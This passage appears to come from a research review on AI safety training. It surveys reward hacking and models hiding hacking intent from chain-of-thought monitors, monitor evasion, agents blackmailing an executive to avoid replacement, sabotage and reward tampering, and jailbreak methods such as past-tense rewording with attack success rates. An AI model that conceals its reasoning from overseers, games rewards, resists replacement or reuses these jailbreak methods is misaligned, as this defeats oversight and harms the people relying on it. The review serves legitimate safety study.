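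Anthropic, like Google, has exposed reasoning to training by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These incidents make it harder to assume that a model reasons openly, though they don't show that the Claude models learned to omit anything, because a reward function with access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise mentions of misconduct.

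### OpenAI's deliberate test

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately studied this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. The model worked as an agent on coding tasks, with access to both the code and the tests. According to a summary by Khalifa and colleagues, the model was o3-mini, and it first learned open hacks such as rewriting its grading scripts. Under stronger optimisation pressure, it began to obscure its intent in its reasoning while still hacking at high rates.

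*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) similarly reports that penalising bad thoughts made them rarer in the reasoning but left most of the misbehaviour in place.

If hacking stays common while open statements of intent become rare, the number of hidden hacks must rise, as in the Gemini run, though the total amount of misconduct need not. The penalty may then have failed to reduce damage to code, and anyone who relies on the reasoning to catch that damage has also lost a safeguard. Losing the safeguard is more serious, because the monitor would report less misconduct even though the model's conduct had not improved.

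### Penalties that never touch the reasoning

One alternative is to penalise only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The Gemini comparison run suggests that this helps keep misconduct visible in the reasoning. But a monitor that checks only the output can also miss hacks, and training then rewards the kinds it misses.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that they trained without written reasoning. In their main environment, the model solved programming problems and could cheat by overriding the tests. They compared two monitors: a judge model that read the answers, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the hidden embeddings. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

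The rewards show how good a monitor has to be. Passing the tests was worth 3 points, working code 0.5, and the standard penalty took away 3. When hacking began to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

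Honest work pays better here. If the monitor's catch rate drops below 75% and its false alarms stay the same, hacking pays better again.

With simple penalties from either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking, even though the monitors had looked accurate before training. To see why, Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, including real ones that had started out more accurate. A real monitor's errors follow patterns, so training can favour the kinds of hack it misses, which isn't possible when the errors are random.

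The hacks themselves changed under the judge. One feature associated with missed hacks appeared in 5% of hacks in the runs without a monitor and 29% in the runs with the judge. The number of hacks with this feature would have risen unless total hacking fell by more than 80%, and most runs still included hacking. This is closer to displacement in the strict sense than the Gemini result, because the unmonitored runs provide a baseline for how common the feature would have been without the penalty. It is still a change in the form of one kind of cheating, not a move to a different kind of harm.

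A second judge would not have fully solved the measurement problem. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. An evaluator comparing a model before and after a penalty should therefore check the work directly whenever possible, rather than rely on a judge model.

Penalties on the output can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories that scored well with a reward model, which predicts human preferences. The reward model didn't score the reasoning, but the reasoning named the online forum the prompts came from 59% of the time after training, up from 1%. When they added penalties for repeated patterns in the stories, the patterns became rarer in the reasoning too.

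This transfer is welcome for a harmless verbal habit but could be a problem for reward hacking, since a penalty on describing a shortcut in the answer might also make the model less likely to describe it in the reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite a finding that monitoring only the output can lead a model to obscure its reasoning. The constant mentions in Google's comparison run suggest that this effect isn't inevitable.

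### Fixing one shortcut and finding another

Baldo and colleagues' main experiments also tested the effect of correcting a list of known shortcuts. They trained a model to reply to patients as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The replies' reward scores kept rising, but their scores on an outside benchmark eventually fell. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

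Their remedy, Dynalize, has a separate language model search recent replies every five training steps for patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty each time, and a judge model applies the current penalties to every reply. Replies beginning with "Okay" at first became more common, as before, then declined once a penalty targeted them. By the end of training, the average reply showed more than four of the patterns on the final penalty list under ordinary training and fewer than two under Dynalize. Quality also held up better, with an average benchmark score late in training of 3.84 under Dynalize and 3.39 under ordinary training.

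They then tried to correct the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies to its original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply was good and showed none of the listed patterns, while the other showed at least one. When they trained the counsellor on the new reward model, the counsellor's scores again rose while the quality of its replies eventually fell. The shortcuts Dynalize found this time were mostly different.

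The counsellor seems to have replaced named shortcuts with unnamed ones, but a list of newly found patterns doesn't show that they were rarer under the old reward model. The search covers only 32 replies at a time, so chance affects what it finds. When Baldo and colleagues trained the counsellor on longer conversations with the *old* reward model, the patterns found overlapped only partly with the first list. Counting the new patterns in the replies from the original run would show whether they had increased.

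The result still gives developers a reason to keep looking for new shortcuts during training. The corrected reward model was no better on its general test set (78.6% accuracy, compared with 78.5% before), and that test did not show that the model would find other ways to exploit the reward model.

### When penalties do reduce misconduct

Penalising misconduct can have results other than concealment. Khalifa and colleagues penalised hacking in the arithmetic puzzle, where they could catch it reliably by checking whether the model had altered the files. Their seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had first learned from a stronger model's worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. With no penalty, reinforcement learning raised its hacking rate to 96%.

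If a hack was detected, its reward fell from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Each penalty brought the hacking rate below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and the model kept improving at the actual puzzle. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned more reward than a failed attempt, so giving honest solutions a higher reward than hacks seems to have been enough.

The benefit also appeared on two sets of ordinary programming problems that the model had not trained on. The table shows hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

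| Test set | No penalty in training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38% | 15% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 14% | 3% |

This is transfer to a different form of cheating, because in the puzzle the model tampered with files, while on HumanEval it wrote answers that fitted only the visible tests. The rate on HumanEval had been only 3% before any of this training, so the penalty prevented much of the increase, but not all of it.

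The experiment didn't test for concealment in the reasoning. On the programming problems, another model had to identify the hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial, so it could have missed some better-disguised hacks. But in the puzzle, leaving a hack out of the reasoning would not have avoided the penalty, so the fall in hacking there is real.

Removing the hacks from the worked examples was even more effective. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any of the penalties. Removing the hacks doesn't push the model towards concealment, but developers have to find the bad examples beforehand. It also won't help with models that discover hacks by themselves, as two of the eight models in the study did.

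Wong and colleagues got better results from output monitors after they set the monitors to flag more answers, used easier problems and chose a more capable judge. With probes, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. In the programming environment, this had stopped the hidden embeddings from drifting in ways that misled the probe, although some hacking continued.

They tried these changes in two other environments. In a medical chat, the model could score points by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge and probe each reduced this by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. When the task was to write short biographies, the model could score points by making up facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

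They conclude that no method completely stopped reward hacking without some loss of performance, and they tested only one small model. Still, the size of the falls in reward hacking shows that a poor result from a simple penalty isn't a reason to give up on penalties altogether.

Larger models may be improving too. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is reassuring if the testers inspected the finished work, but if they mostly searched the reasoning for admissions, part of the drop could be the same effect as in the Gemini run.

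### Making the reasoning informative again

Where training has already made the reasoning less informative, more training can repair much of the damage. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for having reasoning $C$ that is closely tied to its output $Y$. They measure the tie by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

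$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model writes similar reasoning whether or not it takes a shortcut, the reasoning gives little information about the output and the value is low. The method doesn't need examples labelled as misconduct, so it avoids penalising particular statements.

Anwar and Bakker tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, and it restored most or all of the lost usefulness. It also made unsafe behaviour easier to predict in models without this problem. The method makes misconduct easier to see but does not directly discourage it, so developers would still need another way to reduce it. If they penalised the misconduct that the restored reasoning revealed, they would again be training the model to leave misconduct out of its reasoning.

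## How far does safety training reach beyond its examples?

Safety training sometimes, but not always, prevents harms that none of its examples show. Anthropic found that safety training on chats did not stop Claude 4 from blackmailing people in tests where it worked as an agent, but a small set of chats of a different kind almost eliminated the problem.

### A model that blackmailed only as an agent

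In the best-known of these tests, which Anthropic published in 2025, the model plays "Alex", an agent that handles a fictional company's email and has been told to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is changing direction, that an executive, Kyle, will replace Alex that afternoon with a system with opposite goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. They also imply that colleagues have failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive cannot be reached.

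Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 each, GPT-4o in 15 and Qwen3-235B in 9. The misconduct disappeared when the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Because the designers deliberately closed off the harmless options, the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

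Claude 4's safety training may have accidentally rewarded such conduct, or it may not have covered these scenarios, leaving habits from pretraining in place. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* also considers a third explanation, that training in other skills, such as coding, increased the harm by teaching habits that spread to these scenarios.

Anthropic thinks misconduct is largely due to the gap in its safety training. When it ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had accidentally rewarded misconduct, the rate should have risen. Reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour also lowered the rate in another small model. Misconduct fell again when Anthropic trained a model on additional documents before fine-tuning, without changing the fine-tuning data.

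These results are strong evidence against the idea that safety training accidentally rewarded the problem behavior. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the behavior came from habits learned in other training, because the reinforcement learning in these experiments used harmlessness tasks rather than the full mix of coding and other tasks used to train Claude 4. The success of a remedy also doesn't prove what caused the problem.

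In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Anthropic thinks the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI usually go. The name "Claude" seems to restore some of the effect of safety training.

### Habits from pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside support for this explanation. The researchers pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI. They removed most discussion of AI for one model. For two others, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

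| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the first row may partly reflect guessing, but the last row can't. The good documents helped just as much in scenarios they didn't cover.

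Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same further training, based on Olmo 3's data. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the good documents. Habits from pretraining can therefore persist through normal safety training.

The later training also made misaligned choices slightly more common in the model with the good documents, and Tice and colleagues saw the same trend in several other settings. They attribute this to a mismatch between the safety data, which dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests from users, and the test, which dealt with deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. But they didn't test the same later training without the safety examples, so the model may simply have forgotten some of what the documents taught it.

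### Ethical advice that carried over to agents

In its main experiments, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had pretrained the model before publishing the blackmail test, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of that test.

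| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset held about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude resists a temptation much like the one in the test. These helped surprisingly little. For the second dataset, Anthropic added instructions to the prompts when generating the answers, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and let people make the final decision, and removed the instructions before training. Claude resisted the temptation in both datasets, but in the second it tended to discuss why.

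In the advice data, the user faces an ethical problem and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, because operators and regulators should choose it, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Training on chats like this reduced misconduct as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like scenarios. The improvement carried over from chat to agent work, which had not happened with Claude 4's safety data.

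The topic of the chats was not enough, though. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Rewriting can improve an answer's caution and judgement as well as its reasons, so this result is stronger evidence for training on careful answers in general than for training on explanations in particular.

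Anthropic also trained models on documents, written like pretraining text, that discuss the constitution. Training on these documents together with fictional stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many of the stories narrated an AI's thoughts as it handled an ordinary difficult conversation. In direct comparisons, adding stories to the documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic doesn't know which feature of the stories matters, and suspects that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour.

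The remaining experiment changed the form of the safety data but kept the users' requests the same. Anthropic added tool definitions, which the model never needed, and longer, more varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) to chats with harmful requests. Misconduct in the agent scenarios then fell faster during training, an effect Anthropic calls small but significant. The tools and system prompts changed together, so the tools' own contribution is unknown, but adding both takes little effort.

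### When the test joins the training data

Training on scenarios like the blackmail test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misconduct in Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of situations. For an evaluator, this may be worse than no improvement, because the problem remains and the test no longer reveals it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of test scenarios and 20% of other agent tasks, and training on scenarios like the test lowers those rates to 1% and 18%. An evaluator who runs only the test would report a twentyfold improvement, although misconduct in the other tasks fell by only a tenth. The blackmail test was informative because blackmail represented many other harms missing from the safety data. Once the data includes similar scenarios, the blackmail rate is weak evidence of how often the model commits harms the data still omits.

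Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports a preliminary audit in which that model misbehaved less than any other recent frontier model. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better safety data.

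Anthropic reports in its shorter account that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test, so its perfect score is much weaker evidence that safety training reaches beyond its examples than the same score from Opus 4.5.

A broader audit can still miss serious misconduct. After a Claude model attacked real targets in cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures by frontier models acting as agents. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour seen in the cybersecurity incidents, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. These tests will also lose much of their value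 if close copies enter the training data.

### Do reasons help a model refuse?

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) separately tested the value of reasons by studying refusals. They trained two versions of each of two Llama 3.1 models on 5,000 illegal requests and 30,000 harmless ones. One version learned to refuse directly. The other learned to reason through the request, rate the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and base its answer on that rating. A stronger model wrote the training examples by following written guidelines, which the researchers removed from the examples before training.

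The table gives attack success rates. The last three rows are kinds of jailbreak that the training data did not contain.

| Attack | 8B, direct refusal | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusal | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain illegal requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat prompts | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher prompts | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

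Both versions learned to refuse plain requests, but only the reasoning version reliably refused reworded ones. Past-tense requests also succeeded less often against it. Its advantage grew when the researchers added a new guideline about role-play at test time. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising the prompt, the guideline cut the larger reasoning model's failure rate from 58% to 4%, but the directly refusing model's rate only from 94% to 84%.

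In a smaller experiment, training a model only to reason step by step did little by itself. Jailbreak Chat prompts succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 31.5% after direct refusal training. Teaching the model to criticise its own reasoning lowered this to 11%, and teaching it to act on that criticism lowered it to 4.5%. Without the last step, the model sometimes noted that a request was harmful and then answered it. Two methods that work on a model's internal representations, without teaching it reasons, did better than reasoning against persuasion. Attacks succeeded 2% and 4% of the time, compared with 26% for reasoning on the same starting model.

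Wang, Qin and colleagues believe that direct refusal training leaves a model with safety knowledge it fails to use. When they took the safest of 64 answers to each prompt, the smaller model's failure rate on Jailbreak Chat fell from 45.5% to 5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused at random one time in twenty would refuse at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time.

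Their results may also show displacement. They had trained another 8B model to refuse directly, using a smaller dataset of 800 illegal and 2,500 harmless requests. The larger dataset cut failures on plain requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, but raised them from 31.5% to 45.5% on Jailbreak Chat, from 50% to 58% on Self Cipher and from 84% to 92% on persuasion. However, the larger dataset had twelve times as many harmless examples and only about six times as many illegal ones, so refusals made up a smaller share of it. The model may also have become better at following instructions, including those in a jailbreak. In the 70B model, only the Jailbreak Chat failure rate rose.

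A more direct test of giving a model reasons for its rules found almost no benefit. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the rules hold because the constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other rules from one of the five, a rule to favour America. They trained a separate copy of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on each constitution, using documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. The three copies differed little in honesty, misconduct or ability.

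These models also responded alike when the researchers rewarded them for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. By the end of this training, they reasoned before 92% of their harmful answers that the rules didn't apply, for example because the request concerned "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers after the same training, so knowing the rules had evidently made the other models more likely to argue against them.

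The two findings about giving reasons may be compatible. Anthropic's better examples work through the ethics of a particular case, whereas Khursheed and colleagues attached one general justification to each rule. One justification they used, loyalty to a country, is an odd reason to avoid harm. They also trained only one copy of the model per constitution.

### Documents whose effect stays close to home

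If documents about good behaviour can change a model's habits, they should help in many situations developers never thought of. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code.

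On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic chat tests, both kinds of document led to similar scores, both better than with no documents. On agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected results on these tests more than the choice of documents did. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment of either kind may make the subject more prominent for the model, but has no firm explanation.

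Blackmail was one of only two chat tests on which the kind of document mattered, and documents about good behaviour did better on it. So OpenAI and Anthropic agree about the blackmail scenario but differ about how far the benefit spreads. Two differences between their experiments could contribute to this disagreement. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Anthropic combined its documents with other alignment data. Anthropic's documents also described Claude's own constitution, while OpenAI's described fictional AI systems in general.

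*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes close to the question of named and unnamed harms. The models choose ships for a fictional trading company and are supposed to follow a charter with seven rules. Midtraining documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

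Even this partial transfer depended on demonstrations. Many of the documents contained worked examples of the two rules, and when Baines and colleagues replaced these with the same amount of general description, compliance fell in both models. This is discouraging for unnamed harms, because a developer can't write worked examples of avoiding a harm they can't foresee.

The effect was also fragile. In a related experiment, every fine-tuning example was consistent with both the charter and profit-seeking. When the two later conflicted, the GLM model with charter documents chose the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, to favour profit cut this to 13%. The altered model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so an evaluator who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

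### From chat to code

Claude 4's good behaviour in chat failed to carry over to agent work, and the same happened with gpt-oss-20b. Khursheed and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-20b, each on a different constitution. The training made the model less likely to exploit a scoring rule in simple writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful". But as agents on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the trained copies cheated about as often as the original. On Anthropic's agent scenarios, including blackmail, two of the three copies took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original. That could be displacement, but with one copy per constitution and no control, it could as easily be chance or an effect of further training.

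The researchers then trained models in coding environments that reward cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of coding problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained copies also learned to cheat. Filling about a quarter of each training step with chat questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, made no difference to cheating in code. The constitution-trained copies still cheated only about half as often as the original in the simple writing tasks, which were similar to the settings where they had learned the rule against it. Khursheed and colleagues think that agent tasks built around the constitution might have worked better than chats.

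Models that learn to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals. Broad misconduct that follows from narrow training is called emergent misalignment, and this case is known as natural emergent misalignment. It differs from displacement because it comes from rewarding one harm, not from penalizing another.

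Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misconduct rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. Training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this case prevented the spread. However, an earlier outside replication on different models had found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

They then tried to get the same protection by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than a model trained without the documents. Average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs without them. The documents could create a new link between cheating and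 particular ethical opinions, but they could not break the existing link between cheating and misconduct. A model's stated principles after document training are thus a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

Chat tests can entirely miss misbehaviour that a model learns from flawed training environments. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model made unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well when there was no obvious grader. Anthropic doesn't claim that its advice chats and documents would prevent this kind of learning, and says that developers also need rewards that agree with the constitution.

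### The case for a wide reach

The broadest transfer so far comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. The reward favoured fifteen traits, including honesty, caution about irreversible steps and openness to correction. A reasonable control model was trained on the usual data alone with the same amount of computation.

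The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests built by other researchers or teams, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty gains and three losses were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One kind of deceptive tool use became rarer even though the new conversations did not train good conduct with tools.

In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. On coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%. Constitution chats, by contrast, failed to reduce cheating in gpt-oss-20b, but Khursheed and colleagues were rewarding cheating at the same time, and the OpenAI model trained on health conversations is probably much more capable. The few significant losses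 are the first places to look for displacement.

Variety can't be the whole explanation, since conversations from a single field helped widely. In both the OpenAI data and Anthropic's advice chats, a good answer takes judgement because the cases involve competing interests or uncertain facts, and a blanket refusal would score badly. This suggests that the benefit comes from training on principles applied to hard cases, though neither company has compared such cases with easy ones while keeping everything else the same.

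Few independent checks exist. No outside group appears to have repeated Anthropic's advice experiment, and both companies relied partly on private data and tests. Anthropic supported the work of Khursheed and colleagues and employs one of them. The two groups with the most distance from the large developers (Baines and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny) tested documents rather than advice chats. They found narrower and less predictable effects than Anthropic did, but their models were mostly smaller and their training may differ from what the companies do in practice.

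## How do paraphrases show where a refusal ends?

Testers look for where a model's refusal ends by making small changes to a request it refuses. They use paraphrase probes, which change the wording but not the harm, and adjacent-harm probes, which change the harm but keep the wording similar.

In the earlier sick-note example, asking how people used to word such notes is a paraphrase probe, and asking for a forged landlord's reference is an adjacent-harm probe. If the model answers the question about the past, its refusal depended on the wording. If it forges the reference, its refusal didn't extend to the adjacent harm. A tester who changes the wording and the harm at once can't tell which change made the model comply.

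### How to run each probe

| Step | Paraphrase probe | Adjacent-harm probe |
|---|---|---|
| Generate variants | Reword the request | Swap in another harm and keep the rest of the sentence |
| Check the meaning | The variant still asks for the same thing | The variant asks for something different that is also harmful |
| Sample answers | Equal numbers of tries for the original and each variant | The same |
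| Judge the answers | Does the answer fulfil the original request? | Does the answer fulfil the new request? |
| Compare | With answers to the original wording | With answers to the original request and, if possible, with the model before safety training |

Comparing the model's responses before and after safety training matters more for adjacent harms, because the new harm may be milder than the original and the model may have responded to it differently even before training. Zong and colleagues made this comparison for an adjacent harm when they tested privacy questions on a model trained without privacy examples. Most published work on finished models uses paraphrases.

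A tester can control how far a variant moves from the original. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which studies needless refusals, has a model rewrite a text at three distances. The closest version, which is the only paraphrase, keeps every entity, event and action and changes only the words. The next may drop one of them, and the most distant may drop any number.

Rewriting models make mistakes, so the tester also has to check the variants. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) automated this check for about 10,000 harmless prompts in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and kept a variant only if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60 (identical meanings score 1). They also rejected variants whose characters overlapped with the original's by more than 90%, since those were barely rewritten.

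A similarity of 0.60 is a loose standard for harmful requests. A request to forge a sick note and a request to forge a reference could easily meet it, so the check is useful for discarding failed rewrites but can't confirm that the harm stayed the same. To confirm that, a tester needs judges to read both versions and compare what is being requested.

Anonto and colleagues' results also show why testers should look at individual requests as well as the overall refusal rate. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the harmless prompts. The researchers then scored how much each refused prompt differed, token by token, from the five most similar prompts the model had accepted. By this measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

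Each paraphrase should be tried in a new conversation, because earlier questions and refusals can change the next answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for negative opinions about institutions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time just after refusing a more extreme version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Even a harmless question beforehand made all nine models less likely to answer.

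### The past-tense study

The best-known paraphrase probe is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense study from 2024. They took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a question about the past, up to 20 times. An attack succeeded if at least one rewrite got a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table shows results for some of the models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

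| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 tries | Future tense, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

The future tense worked less well than the past tense on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but the future-tense test is a useful control because both rewrites turn an instruction into a question. The question form alone therefore can't explain why the past tense did better.

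The size of the effect depends on the judge. With a Llama-3 judge, the measured success rate of past-tense requests on GPT-4o was 65% instead of 88%. Some of the difference may come from vague answers. The o1 models, for instance, often gave general information about a task instead of doing it.

Past-tense rewrites succeeded almost every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that requests in the second group contain telltale words that remain after the rewriting. If so, the models refused partly because of those words.

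### Why 20 tries are not comparable with one

If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each of 20 independent tries has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. A model that refuses a request nine times out of ten can therefore get the same score as GPT-4o.

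A single past-tense rewrite got GPT-4o to answer 57% of the requests. Twenty tries raised that to 88%, though the success rate began to level off after about ten. If every request had a 57% chance on every try, three tries would have reached 92% and 20 almost exactly 100%. The actual rate was lower because some requests were harder to get answered than others, and GPT-4o refused about one in eight on all 20 tries.

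The formula therefore works for a single request with a fixed chance of success, but not for an average over many requests. Suppose 88 of 100 requests each succeed on 65% of tries and the other 12 never succeed. The average success rate is then 57% after one try and 88% after 20, as in the study. In this mixture, the success rate would level off after about five tries, so the real set probably also included some requests that rarely succeeded.

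A single-try rate estimates how often a user who asks once gets a harmful answer, while a best-of-20 rate estimates how often an attacker who tries 20 times gets at least one. Comparing a direct request tried once with a paraphrase tried 20 times therefore mixes the effect of wording with the effect of persistence. If each direct request had a 1% chance of success, 20 tries would raise that to 18% with the same wording. A fairer comparison gives each wording one try. For GPT-4o, the success rate is then 1% for direct requests and 57% for paraphrases, so the effect of wording is still very large.

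Repeated tries also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 18% of requests after 20 tries each. If it wrongly flags 5%, the model will appear to fail on 64%.

### Adding past-tense examples

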